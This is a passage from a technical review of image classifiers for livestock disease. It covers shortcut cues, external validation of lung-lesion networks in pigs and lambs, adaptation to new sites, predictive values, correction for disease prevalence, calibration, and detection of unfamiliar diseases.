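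Unlike most livestock studies, Elmaria and colleagues measured where their Grad-CAM maps were most active. In thermal pictures of cows, 42.9 percent of the strongest activation was outside the udder. The share was about the same for correct answers (43.1 percent) and wrong ones (41.1 percent), so activation in the background did not explain the errors. But the overall figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the frame the udder filled. If it filled 57 percent of the average picture, activation scattered at random would give the same result. The outline of the udder was also only approximate, because a program located it by detecting a large warm area.

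Changing the suspected cue and measuring the effect is a more direct test. *From What to How* (2025) describes a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, built much like Valerio and Ticona's, with a linear layer on top of a CLIP-type network. The researchers suspected that it treated a red tint as a sign that a mark was harmless. When they altered the red colouring in the test pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 percent, while accuracy on other marks rose from 68.1 to 82.8 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, fell by only about 3 points, so a team that reported only that figure would have missed most of the change. For cattle, a team could paint out the gloves or replace pasture with concrete and count how many predictions change.

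### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is to collect images of every class from several sources, in similar proportions. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* tested this with two devices that make medical images using light and sound, varying how strongly the device predicted disease. The phi coefficient, which measures the strength of this link, is 0 when knowing the device does not help predict the label and 1 or −1 when the device predicts it perfectly. If 75 of 100 diseased people and 25 of 100 healthy people were scanned on one device and the rest on the other, phi would be 0.5 or −0.5.

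A classifier trained on data with a phi correlation of −0.5 between device and disease did well only when the test data had the same link or a stronger one. Its AUC dropped sharply when the link weakened or reversed, even though both classes were present on both devices in training. A classifier trained with no link performed about equally well on every test set. For cattle, the equivalent of training with no link is to photograph sick and healthy animals on every farm, with the same phones and on the same visits.

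Adding sources without checking their balance across classes can make the problem worse. Noyan describes an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, of which 18 had only field pictures, 28 had only laboratory pictures, and 12 had both. A network could rule out many classes by telling field pictures from laboratory ones. A livestock team should therefore publish a table of classes by sources, like the invented one above, before reporting any accuracy.

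A fixed photographic protocol addresses the problem when images are collected. It might specify the body part, distance, angle and lighting, and require the same views of healthy animals. This follows a principle of experimental design that anything that might affect the picture should be held constant or varied at random between the classes. Direct evidence of how much this improves livestock classifiers is hard to find. Fixed equipment is not enough by itself. In the hen study, each fixed camera filmed only good layers or only poor ones.

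Cropping to the lesion or removing the background is more common, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Adaptive Hybrid Optimizer based Framework for Lumpy Skin Disease Identification* cut out the cow and replaced the background with blue. In *Using AI to Differentiate Mpox From Common Skin Lesions*, saliency maps often highlighted the background in whole photographs and shifted to the lesions after cropping. That shift is partly inevitable, since a crop leaves little background to highlight.

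*Individual dairy cow identification based on lightweight convolutional neural network* reports 98.3 percent accuracy after the network was retrained on images of cows without backgrounds, compared with 98.0 percent with backgrounds. The coats evidently contained enough information to identify each cow. The original network might still have been using the barn, because retraining only shows that a network can identify the cows without it.

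Cropped images can also contain shortcuts. Blur and lighting affect the lesion as well as the background, and a small area enlarged from a distant photograph looks softer than a true close-up. In the thermal study, the camera may have rescaled its colours to the warmest and coolest points in each picture. If so, a hot object behind the cow would change the colours of her udder, and cropping afterwards would not undo that. Healthy animals have no lesion to crop, so the team has to crop the same body parts at the same scale in both groups. Otherwise, differences in body part or scale will indicate the class.

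Low-information baselines show how much of a classifier's score could come from a shortcut, though they don't remove the shortcut. Valerio and Ticona recommend training the same final layer on thumbnails, colour histograms and shuffled labels, which takes only minutes, and publishing those results beside the main one. A team could also test inputs that contain no lesion, such as the corners of the picture or the file's original dimensions. If the file dimensions alone predict the disease, the disease classes are unevenly spread across image sources.

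The right baseline depends on the disease. An image reduced to sixteen blocks can't show a blister, so a high score on cattle mouths must come from something other than the blisters. In chicken droppings, though, colour is itself a sign of disease, and Islam and colleagues built a fairly accurate classifier largely from measurements of colour and texture. A high score from a colour histogram of droppings could therefore reflect the disease, the litter or the light. Pictures of the litter alone, with the droppings cropped out, would be a better control.

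## Does accuracy hold on new farms, cameras and species?

A classifier that relies on a shortcut fails where the shortcut is missing. A classifier that has learned real signs of disease can also lose accuracy on a new farm, because the photographs or the disease may look different there. Very few livestock studies have measured this loss, and their results vary. The thermal mastitis classifier did much worse on a second farm, but a network trained on pig lungs agreed fairly well with experienced veterinarians about lamb lungs.

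### What changes from one site to another

Many differences between farms affect images of sick and healthy animals alike. Pi and colleagues list lighting, camera set-up, breed, coat pattern and stocking density. *Recent Advances in Vision-Based Beef Cattle Body Measurement Technologies* adds barn structure, flooring and camera mounting. The phone and the person holding it also affect the image. Dwivedi and colleagues' digital dermatitis app did worse in live use, where light, angle and distance varied.

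Other differences change how the disease looks. *Cross-species AI* points out that pneumonia is bright red in its acute stage, then turns greyish and shrinks. Pigs slaughtered at ten months may therefore have more old, grey lesions than pigs slaughtered at five. Some strains of Newcastle disease virus mainly attack the gut and others the lungs or nerves, so droppings from birds inoculated with one strain may look different from those in an outbreak of another. A dark-coated breed changes the whole picture and also makes redness harder to see.

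A team can detect a change in the pictures using only healthy animals. Suppose it photographs 100 healthy cows on the new farm and the classifier flags 20 of them, when it used to flag five. Something about the pictures has probably changed, and training on more varied light, phones and coats should help. But the team needs sick animals from the new site to test whether the classifier recognises the local form of a disease. It also needs them if the training pictures lack a lesion stage, because brightening or cropping existing pictures can't add one.

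Measured accuracy can also change when a different person decides which animals are sick. This makes it harder to interpret the three tests researchers have run on an Italian neural network for lung lesions.

### One pneumonia network, three tests

Bonicelli, Trachtman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Convolutional Neural Networks to Score Pneumonia in Slaughtered Pigs*, used photographs of lungs from two abattoirs in Italy and one in Spain. The Italian pigs weighed about 160 kg and the Spanish pigs about 90 kg. Veterinarians took the photographs with four models of phone and drew outlines on 7,564 of them. The team randomly assigned 7,154 of these to training and 410 to testing.

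The network draws outlines too. For every pixel, it decides whether the pixel belongs to the lung, to a lesion, or to the front lobe where that has folded over the rest. The severity score is

lesion pixels / (lung pixels + folded lobe pixels)

Dividing by lung size keeps the score about the same whether the phone was near or far, which removes one difference between sites. A lung counts as diseased if the network outlines any lesion.

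The test was internal, since the random split put lungs from the same abattoirs, and probably the same batches of pigs, in both the training and test sets. On the 410 test pictures, sensitivity was 98.8 percent over 251 diseased lungs, and specificity was 99.4 percent, with one false alarm among 159 healthy lungs. The network found every lesion larger than 2 percent of the lung surface, but only 13 of 16 smaller ones (81 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 54 to 96 percent).

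The next test, in *Scoring Enzootic Pneumonia-like Lesions in Slaughtered Pigs* (Hattab, Porrello and colleagues, 2023), changed the reference standard more than the pictures. A veterinarian inspected and felt 441 lungs on the slaughter line while a colleague photographed them. The pigs were again heavy ones, the phone was a model already used for the training pictures, and the paper doesn't describe the abattoir as new. Specificity was 95.6 percent (172 of 180) and sensitivity was 85.1 percent (222 of 261, interval about 80 to 89 percent).

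Of the 39 diseased lungs that the network missed, 34 had the lowest possible score, given for a lesion covering less than a quarter of one lobe. The published quartiles imply that at most 65 lungs had that score, so the network missed at least half of them. An examiner can feel small firm patches that don't show in a photograph. One missed lesion was in a lobe hidden from the camera, and small blood clots and slightly rotated lobes also hid some lesions. Some of the drop in sensitivity is therefore due to the limits of photographs, and a veterinarian looking at the same pictures might have missed those lesions too.

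### From pigs to lambs

The third test, in *Cross-species AI*, applied the network trained on pig lungs to 229 lamb lungs without retraining it. The lamb lungs came from several Italian abattoirs with different lighting and backgrounds. Pig lungs have more visible connective tissue between their lobules, and pigs usually pass through a scalding tank, which leaves marks on the organs. The lesions differ less between the species, appearing in both as well-defined reddish to grey or brown patches towards the front of the lung. This similarity may be why the transfer worked as well as it did.

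The network's specificity depends heavily on which of five veterinarians' judgments of the photographs are treated as correct. The paper reports a specificity of 0.88 to 0.91 against veterinarians A, B and C, but only 0.50 against D and 0.45 against E. Sensitivity was 0.87 or 0.88 against all five.

Those labels must have been swapped. The network called only 61 lungs diseased, so it can't have found 88 percent of the 95 that D called diseased, which would be about 84. With the two measures switched, the figures closely fit the published counts and kappas, so the table shows them that way.

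| Veterinarian | Lungs called diseased | Network's sensitivity | Network's specificity | Kappa with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, farm animal pathologist | 45 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| B, farm animal pathologist | 45 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| C, doctoral student in respiratory disease | 44 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| D, pig practitioner | 95 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| E, recent graduate | 104 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

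After the correction, if D and E are right, the network misses about half the diseased lambs rather than raising too many false alarms. If A, B and C are right, it finds about nine in ten diseased lambs and wrongly flags about one healthy lung in eight.

The paper treats A, B and C's judgments as correct, arguing that D and E mistook marks left by slaughter for pneumonia. This is plausible, since A, B and C agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.81 to 0.91). D and E agreed only moderately with each other (0.60), so they weren't applying a consistent alternative standard. But the study reports no microscopy or palpation that could settle the matter. Veterinarian A had also helped to train the network, so the network's agreement with A partly reflects A's way of reading lungs. The network agreed slightly more with B, but B and A judged almost every lung alike, so B is hardly an independent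 check.

The network found lesions in nine lungs that all five veterinarians called healthy, and it missed two that all five called diseased. Most of these errors involved slaughter marks or shadows. Even if only those nine lungs count as false alarms, specificity on lambs was probably lower than in the first pig test, which had one false alarm.

Disagreement between assessors is common at slaughter. *Validation of an automated system for at-slaughter assessment of footpad dermatitis*, a study of broiler chickens, reports that three assessors reached kappas of 0.46 to 0.66 during training but only 0.33 to 0.47 on a larger, more varied set of pictures. A classifier's apparent accuracy would therefore depend on which assessor it was scored against.

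A Spanish system for pig lungs did much worse than the Italian one. In *Scoring of swine lung images*, Valeris-Chacin, Garcia-Morante and colleagues (2025) tested AI DIAGNOS, a program from the veterinary company HIPRA trained on 13,864 pictures, with a reported accuracy of 85 percent. On 1,000 new pictures from one Spanish abattoir, its balanced accuracy was 0.63 for telling lungs with lesions from lungs without. For scoring each lobe from 0 to 4, it was 0.24 to 0.36, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

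The fall from 85 to 63 percent overstates the loss, because the first figure is plain accuracy, the second is balanced accuracy, and most lobes probably had no lesion. The reference scores were also unreliable. Only one person scored each of the 1,000 pictures. When five evaluators scored the same 50 lungs, the intraclass correlation of their total scores was 0.52, even though four of them had helped to score the training pictures. The three evaluators who scored pictures repeatedly were much more consistent with themselves (0.86 to 0.99). A program that perfectly reproduced one evaluator's scoring would therefore still have agreed poorly with the others.

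### Internal and external results side by side

A non-exhaustive search of PubMed Central and arXiv found only one livestock disease classifier clearly tested on a farm that had supplied none of its training images, the thermal mastitis classifier of Elmaria and colleagues. The table compares it with the lung studies, which varied factors other than the farm, and with a test of cattle behaviour from Yang and Zhang (2026), *Retrospective Evaluation of Livestock Monitoring Replay Controllers Under Limited Evidence*.

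| Task | Internal result | Later or outside result | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastitis, thermal images (Elmaria and colleagues) | Accuracy 83.5%, AUC 0.914 | Accuracy 60.0%, AUC 0.656 | Farm, cows and date |
| Pneumonia, pig lungs (Bonicelli and colleagues; Hattab and colleagues) | Sensitivity 98.8%, specificity 99.4% | Sensitivity 85.1%, specificity 95.6% | Pigs and a stricter reference |
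| Same network, lamb lungs (*Cross-species AI*) | As above | Sensitivity 88–91% or 45–50%, specificity 87–88% | Species, background and reference |
| Pneumonia, pig lungs (Valeris-Chacin and colleagues) | Accuracy 85% | Balanced accuracy 63% | Pictures from one abattoir |
| Behaviour, not disease (Yang and Zhang) | Accuracy 62.7% | Accuracy 29.0% | Barn, cameras and cows |

The mastitis classifier missed 16 of the 40 affected cows on the new farm and wrongly flagged 18 of the 45 healthy ones. Its probabilities were also far too confident. A recalibration gave an intercept of −0.184 and a slope of 0.194, where perfect calibration gives 0 and 1. Read in the usual way, this means

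corrected log odds = −0.184 + 0.194 × stated log odds

A stated probability of 90 percent has log odds of 2.20, which the correction reduces to 0.24, or 56 percent. A stated probability of 10 percent becomes 35 percent. On this farm, the cows the classifier rated most and least likely to be diseased differed much less in risk than their stated probabilities did.

The team also ran its own older classifier on the same 85 cows. The two classifiers agreed well with each other (kappa 0.65) but only slightly with the milk test (0.20 and 0.18). Elmaria and colleagues suggest that both may detect a real pattern of warmth that the milk test only partly reflects. Alternatively, both may have picked up the same irrelevant cues from the 976 pictures they were trained on. Somatic cell counts, a laboratory measure of inflammation in milk, favour the second explanation. They were clearly higher in cows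 that failed the milk test but had no detectable relation to the new classifier's classifications.

The fall in accuracy in Yang and Zhang's cow behaviour study is less dramatic than it looks. They trained a classifier to tell standing, feeding and lying cows apart, using cut-out pictures of six cows. They tested it on four other cows in the same barn, filmed by the same cameras on the same day, and then on a separate public dataset. Standing cows made up 61.4 percent of the first test and 28.5 percent of the second, so a program that always answered "standing" would have shown almost exactly the published fall.

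Macro-F1 is a better guide here. It fell from 0.527 on the first dataset to 0.167 on the second. Always answering "standing" would score 0.254 on the first and 0.148 on the second, so the classifier had learned something about the first barn, but almost none of it worked on the second dataset. In the first barn, it recognised 43 of 60 pictures of a lying cow, although all 60 showed the same cow. The original video frames also differed in size, from 4,480 × 2,800 pixels in the first dataset to 256 × 256 in the second, and the two datasets may not define feeding in the same way.

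Several studies tested their classifiers on separate images or animals, but not at an identified new site. D'Angelo, Sciota and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting ear lesions in slaughtered pigs through open-source convolutional neural networks*, report an accuracy of 0.88 on their main test set and 0.89 on a supplementary set of 300 ears. But the extra ears came from the same pool of carcasses at the same three abattoirs, so the second figure is weak evidence of accuracy at other abattoirs. The cattle networks of Valerio and Ticona performed well on outside pictures, but these came from public collections rather than identified farms. Bao and colleagues tested their mastitis system on separate cows, but on the same farm in the same season.

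The largest field tests concern lameness. *Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows* describes two evaluations of CattleEye, a commercial system that films cows from above as they leave the milking parlour. In three herds with 903 cows, it agreed with two veterinarians more than 80 percent of the time about whether a cow was lame. A second study covered 7,709 cows on 11 British farms and reported strong agreement. Both studies included far more animals than any test of a photograph classifier in this report. However, the company hasn't disclosed the network, and there is no internal score to show how much accuracy the system lost on these farms. The 80 percent agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing the share of lame cows.

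Kim and Kang find that studies across livestock imaging repeatedly report having too few farms and too little external validation. Testing on photographs from a later year, as Shagor and colleagues did with cattle, is easier to arrange than testing on a new farm but doesn't replace it.

### Adapting a classifier with a few local pictures

If a classifier does badly on a new farm, the team can retrain part of it on images from that farm. No livestock disease study in the same search had measured how much this helps. *Video-Based Detection of Dairy Cow Hoof-Slipping Behaviour* tested a hoof-tracking system on a second farm, with a different floor and camera, after retraining the tracking network there. This shows that the method can work on another farm after retraining, but not how much the retraining helped.

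Studies of crop disease provide better evidence, and they show that accuracy can drop severely in new settings. In *AgriPath* (2026), networks that reached an F1 of about 97 percent on laboratory photographs of leaves scored about 70 to 75 percent on field photographs. Earlier work on more than 220,000 field photographs found macro-F1 scores of 98 to 99.5 percent when the test leaves came from the same fields as the training leaves, and 50 to 88 percent when they came from other fields.

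Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi (2025), in *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples*, tested how far ten labelled pictures per class from the new fields could close the accuracy gap. They used 223,073 pictures of cucumber, tomato and aubergine leaves from 23 fields, and started from the same pretrained network each time. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the classes, in percent.

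| Use of the new pictures | Cucumber | Tomato | Aubergine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| Added to the old training pictures | 64.9 | 72.1 | 81.9 |
| Used to retrain only the final layer | 68.4 | 77.1 | 84.5 |
| Used as reference examples throughout training | 77.2 | 78.3 | 85.2 |

For cucumber, adding 110 new pictures to the 97,900 old ones raised F1 by 17 points. Retraining only the final layer worked even better.

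The last method adds a second penalty during training. For each training picture, the program picks one reference example from every class and measures how far the picture's list of features lies from each example's list. It then turns the distances into shares:

share of class i = exp(−dᵢ²) / (exp(−d₁²) + exp(−d₂²) + … )

A leaf with grey mould might lie at a distance of 1 from the grey mould example and 2 from the healthy one. With only these two classes, the shares are 0.95 for grey mould and 0.05 for healthy. Training with cross-entropy on these shares moves pictures of the same disease closer together and pictures of different diseases further apart. The program takes each reference example from the new fields 70 percent of the time, which brings pictures from the old fields close to their counterparts from the new ones. Without this preference, new pictures would come up less than 2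 percent of the time. That version gained only 1.4 points on cucumber and lost 4.5 on aubergine.

The gains were largest for diseases on which the original network had failed almost completely. The F1 for bacterial spot of cucumber rose from 1.7 percent to 77.0 percent after the team retrained the final layer. The network had already been trained on 4,362 pictures of this disease, so thousands of examples had not been enough to make it reliable in a different field. Other classes barely improved, such as mosaic disease of cucumber, which stayed at about 58 percent.

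Livestock teams should expect a smaller gain from adaptation. Nogami and colleagues began with tens of thousands of pictures per crop, so the network may already have had most of the features it needed. They kept the ten adaptation pictures out of the test set but don't say whether they also kept out other pictures of the same plants, so leakage may account for part of the gain.

The ten pictures are also harder to get. If 2 percent of the cows on a farm have a disease, a team has to examine about 500 to find ten cases. For foot-and-mouth disease, a team could find ten local cases only after an outbreak had begun.

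Unlabelled pictures are much cheaper than labelled ones, and some methods use them to make the features from the new site resemble those from the old one. Nogami and colleagues note that these methods need many pictures and become less effective when the sites differ greatly. The methods can also introduce errors if the mix of diseases differs between sites. For example, if a third of the old pictures showed sick animals and the new farm has none, matching the features would make those of some healthy cows resemble those of sick ones.

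A team with only healthy animals from the new farm can still adjust the decision threshold. If the classifier flags 20 of 100 healthy cows, raising the threshold until it flags five brings specificity back to 95 percent. The team won't know how many more cases the higher threshold misses until it can test the classifier on sick animals from that farm. No threshold would have been satisfactory for the mastitis classifier, because it had an AUC of 0.656 and often ranked healthy cows above affected ones.

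Whatever the method, the animals used to adapt a classifier can't also be used to test it. A farm with 30 confirmed cases might use 10 to adapt the classifier and keep 20 to test it. If the adapted classifier found 18 of those 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 68 to 99 percent.

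## What does a positive result mean on a working farm?

A classifier can keep its full accuracy on a new farm and still raise mostly false alarms. When a disease is rare, a small error rate among thousands of healthy animals produces more alarms than the few sick animals do. A farmer needs to know how likely a flagged animal is to be ill, which depends on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and on prevalence, the share of animals that have the disease at the time.

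### Predictive values

Suppose a classifier with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity screens 10,000 cattle, 1 percent of which have the disease. It finds 95 of the 100 sick animals. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 healthy ones, or 495 animals. Only 95 of the 590 flagged animals are sick, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 16 percent.

With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and P for prevalence, the general formulas are

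PPV = Se × P / (Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P))

NPV = Sp × (1 − P) / (Sp × (1 − P) + (1 − Se) × P)

The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared animals that are free of the disease. Here it is 9,405 of 9,410, or 99.95 percent. It is high mainly because 99 percent of the cattle were healthy to begin with.

The table gives the PPV at 95 percent sensitivity.

| Prevalence | Specificity 81.9% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
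|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 37% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

Valerio and Ticona tested six networks on external cattle pictures. CLIP was the best at recognizing healthy animals, correctly classifying 81.9 percent of them. At that rate, it would raise about 1,790 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy cattle. The worst network correctly classified 58.5 percent of healthy animals and would raise about 4,100 false alarms.

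A test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy animals corresponds to the top row. Precision reported on such a set can therefore be far higher than precision on a working farm.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest that measured this effect in human medicine. Eleven teams tried to detect early tumours in endoscope pictures of the oesophagus. The winning entry had an AUC of 0.92. When its threshold was set to find 90 percent of cases, 32 percent of its alarms were right on the full test set, where about 12 percent of the pictures showed a tumour. On samples with 100 healthy pictures for each diseased one, that figure fell to 3.5 percent, and no team reached 4 percent.

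The relevant prevalence is the one among the animals photographed. If a farmer photographs only cows that already look unwell, and 20 percent of them have the disease, 83 percent of the 95 percent classifier's alarms would be correct. But the cows without the disease have scratches, insect bites and other illnesses, so specificity will probably be lower than among healthy cows.

### Screening a whole herd

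The more animals a farmer tests, the more likely it is that at least one healthy animal tests positive. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive among n healthy animals is 1 − Spⁿ, where Sp is the specificity. For ten healthy animals at 95 percent specificity, the chance is about 40 percent.

*Successful Application of the Gamma-Interferon Assay in a Bovine Tuberculosis Eradication Program* uses this formula to evaluate a blood test in French herds averaging 76 animals. In a disease-free herd of that size, a classifier with 95 percent specificity would have a 98 percent chance of giving at least one false positive. At 99.9 percent specificity, the chance would be 7 percent.

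Established tests also flag healthy animals. *Towards Risk-Based Test Protocols* examines the tuberculosis skin test for British cattle. Using the mean of published specificities, it predicts that nine in ten tests of an average-sized, disease-free herd would flag at least one healthy cow. Using the government's specificity estimate of 99.9 percent, it predicts that one in ten would.

One solution is to act only when several animals test positive. With 50 healthy cows and 95 percent specificity, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 percent, but the chance of six or more is only 4 percent. But if two of the 50 cows are infected, the chance of six or more alarms is still only 21 percent. *Strategies for screening young stock for antibodies* found the same trade-off in testing groups of five or ten cattle for bovine viral diarrhoea.

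Such a rule works best for infections that have already spread through the herd. *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle* notes that herd-level specificity depends only on the test and the number of animals sampled, while herd-level sensitivity also depends on how common the infection is in the herd. Testing ten animals per herd would detect an estimated 84 percent of herds where 15 percent of cattle had antibodies to brucellosis, a bacterial infection, and 91 percent of those where 20 percent did.

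False alarms from photographs taken on the same farm are unlikely to be independent, because the animals share the same light, mud and breed. Ten alarms in one barn could therefore be caused by an outbreak or by poor lighting.

A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 19 for a classifier with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity. At 1 percent prevalence, the odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 16 percent. A second positive from an equally accurate, independent test would raise the probability to 78 percent. A second photograph would add much less, because a classifier that mistook a scar for disease once would probably do so again. A PCR test is therefore a better way to confirm a positive result.

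### Correcting probabilities for the farm

A classifier's stated probability, such as "80% lumpy skin disease", reflects the mix of classes in training. The correction for a farm with a different mix is

new odds = old odds × (field prior odds / training prior odds)

The prior odds are the number of diseased animals for each healthy one. Suppose a network was trained on equal numbers of diseased and healthy animals, so its training prior odds are 1. If it gives an animal an 80 percent probability of disease, the odds are 4. If 2 percent of animals on the farm have the disease, the field prior odds are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying the network's odds by the field prior odds and dividing by the training prior odds gives 4 × 0.0204 / 1 = 0.082, a probability of about 7.5 percent.

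In an outbreak affecting 30 percent of the herd, the same output would mean a 63 percent chance that the animal has the disease. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) also uses an outbreak as its example of when a classifier's results should change.

With more than two classes, the program multiplies each class's share by the ratio of its frequency in the field to its frequency in training, then rescales the shares to add up to one (*Shift Happens*, 2021). The photograph in the softmax example had shares of 0.18 for healthy, 0.79 for lumpy skin disease and 0.04 for foot-and-mouth disease. If the three classes were equally common in training, but 97 percent of the farm's animals are healthy, 2 percent have lumpy skin disease and 1 percent have foot-and-mouth disease, the corrected shares are 0.91, 0.08 and 0.002.

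If the team rebalanced the classes during training, the correction should use the odds of disease in the rebalanced data as the training odds. In a two-class problem, the correction doesn't change how the animals rank, but it lets the farmer see how weak the evidence is.

The correction assumes that the proportion of sick animals differs between the training data and the field, but that sick and healthy animals each look the same in both. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that this assumption often holds in medicine because the disease produces the features that the classifier uses, while its prevalence varies between populations.

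Correcting a classifier's output for the disease's prevalence on the farm fails if the training pictures show advanced cases and the farm has early ones, or if the healthy animals in the pictures are clean show cattle and the farm's cows are muddy. Suppose mud makes healthy cows receive an output of 80 percent just as often as sick cows do. That output then carries no information about the disease, so the probability that a cow receiving it is sick equals the prevalence, 2 percent. The correction would give 7.5 percent for a classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy animals.

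The farm's prevalence is often unknown. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports that, across 30 medical image tasks, class frequencies could be estimated accurately without labelling any new pictures. A simple method subtracts the expected false alarms from the share of animals flagged:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the herd of 10,000, the classifier flagged 590 animals, or 5.9 percent, from which the formula correctly estimates a prevalence of 1 percent. But if poor light lowered specificity from 95 to 94 percent, the classifier would flag 689 animals, and a farmer still using 95 percent in the formula would get 2.1 percent, about twice the true prevalence.

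*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a change in the images can alter a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. The method it proposes for telling the two apart worked on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs.

### How well calibrated are the cattle networks?

Prior correction also assumes that the classifier was calibrated for the training mix, meaning that its probabilities matched how often its predictions were right. For example, about 80 percent of the pictures it labelled with 80 percent confidence should have the correct label.

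The expected calibration error is the average gap between a network's accuracy and its mean confidence, calculated over bins of predictions grouped by confidence in the chosen label. Each bin is weighted by its number of pictures. If one bin has 60 pictures with a mean confidence of 0.95 and 54 are correct, the gap is 0.05. If the only other bin has 40 pictures with a mean confidence of 0.70 and 30 are correct, the gap is also 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.05.

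Valerio and Ticona used the multi-class version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all classes in each picture and averages these sums over the pictures, so it runs from 0 to 2. The photograph in the softmax example would score 0.08 if the cow had lumpy skin disease and 1.57 if she had foot-and-mouth disease.

The Brier skill score compares this result with a simple forecast that gives every picture the class frequencies of the test set:

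skill = 1 − (network's Brier score / simple forecast's Brier score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means the network's probabilities are no better than the class frequencies, and a negative value means they are worse. A low calibration error alone is not enough because, as Flores and colleagues point out, a forecast that gives every case the same probability can be perfectly calibrated but useless for decisions.

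Temperature scaling is a method for correcting overconfidence. It divides every class score by a number T, fitted on validation pictures, before the softmax step. With T = 1.243, the example's probability of lumpy skin disease falls from 79 to 72 percent. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label does not change.

Valerio and Ticona give these results after temperature scaling. Lower is better for calibration error and Brier score, and higher is better for skill.

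| Network | Calibration error, development | Calibration error, external | Brier score, external | Skill, external | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.233 | 0.478 | 1.061 |
| ViT-B/16 AugReg | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.253 | 0.433 | 1.049 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.255 | 0.429 | 1.218 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.281 | 0.370 | 1.045 |
| ResNet50-BiT | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.307 | 0.313 | 1.243 |
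| MAE ViT-B/16 | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.460 | −0.030 | 1.184 |

Calibration on the development pictures poorly predicted calibration on other pictures. ResNet50-BiT had the lowest calibration error of the six models on the development pictures but the second highest on the external pictures.

MAE had a balanced accuracy of 0.819 on the external pictures, but its skill was −0.030. It was weak on healthy animals, which made up 71 percent of the pictures, and balanced accuracy did not reflect this fully because it gives each class equal weight.

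MAE's recalls imply that it labelled about 68 percent of all pictures correctly, fewer than it would have by labelling every picture healthy. The paper says it classified more than four in five correctly, but that figure is its balanced accuracy, not its plain accuracy. MAE was also overconfident at every level of confidence.

Temperature scaling improved external calibration for three networks and worsened it for the other three. Fitting a separate scale for each class lowered the calibration error for all six. For MAE, the error was 0.040 with separate scales and 0.122 with a single temperature fitted to the same averaged probabilities. The networks' calibration errors therefore differed between classes, which a single temperature cannot correct. The class weights used in training may have contributed, since rebalancing distorts probabilities.

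Skill would be much lower in an ordinary herd. If 1 percent of the animals are diseased, the simple forecast has a Brier score of only about 0.02. Each healthy animal labeled as diseased scores at least 0.5, so CLIP's 18.1 percent error rate on healthy animals alone would give it an average of at least 0.09. Without prior correction, even the best of the six networks would therefore have a skill below −3.

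### Diseases outside the class list

These probabilities are also valid only if every animal belongs to one of the listed classes, and prior correction only redistributes probability among those classes. Valerio and Ticona list the lack of an option to decline a diagnosis as a limitation of their study.

Classifiers for human skin disease have done badly on unfamiliar conditions. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, asked contest entrants to recognise eight categories of skin lesion and flag anything else as unknown. The algorithms beat dermatologists in most categories, but on unfamiliar conditions they were right only 6 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the dermatologists. The 25 best algorithms labelled 47 percent of the unfamiliar pictures as cancer or another malignant condition.

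The simplest way to withhold a diagnosis is to report no result when the classifier's confidence is below a cutoff. This can catch doubtful cases of known diseases, but someone then has to examine those animals. In *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, a cutoff of 0.8 rejected 442 of 2,303 images (19 percent).

Low confidence is a much poorer sign of an unfamiliar disease. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared how well 24 rejection methods separated familiar images from similar but unfamiliar ones, using brain scans, surgical video and microscope images of tumour tissue. Using the network's highest probability as the measure of confidence gave an average AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

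ViM, which also measures how unusual the picture's internal features are, reached 0.81. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar pictures, it still accepted about half of the unfamiliar ones. At that threshold, a farm with 10,000 animals would examine about 500 with familiar conditions and miss about half of those with unfamiliar diseases.

A network can even assign higher confidence to pictures of things missing from its training data. When the network labelled pictures from the surgical video "grasper", a gripping instrument, its average confidence was 79 percent for familiar pictures and 94 percent for pictures of unfamiliar robotic instruments.

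The best method, MDSEns, measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures at several layers of the network. Its average AUC was 0.96. It worked almost perfectly when the unfamiliar tissue came from another species, scanner and laboratory, but much less well on a different tumour type from the same scanner and laboratory. A new cattle disease photographed with the farm's usual phone is more like the second case.

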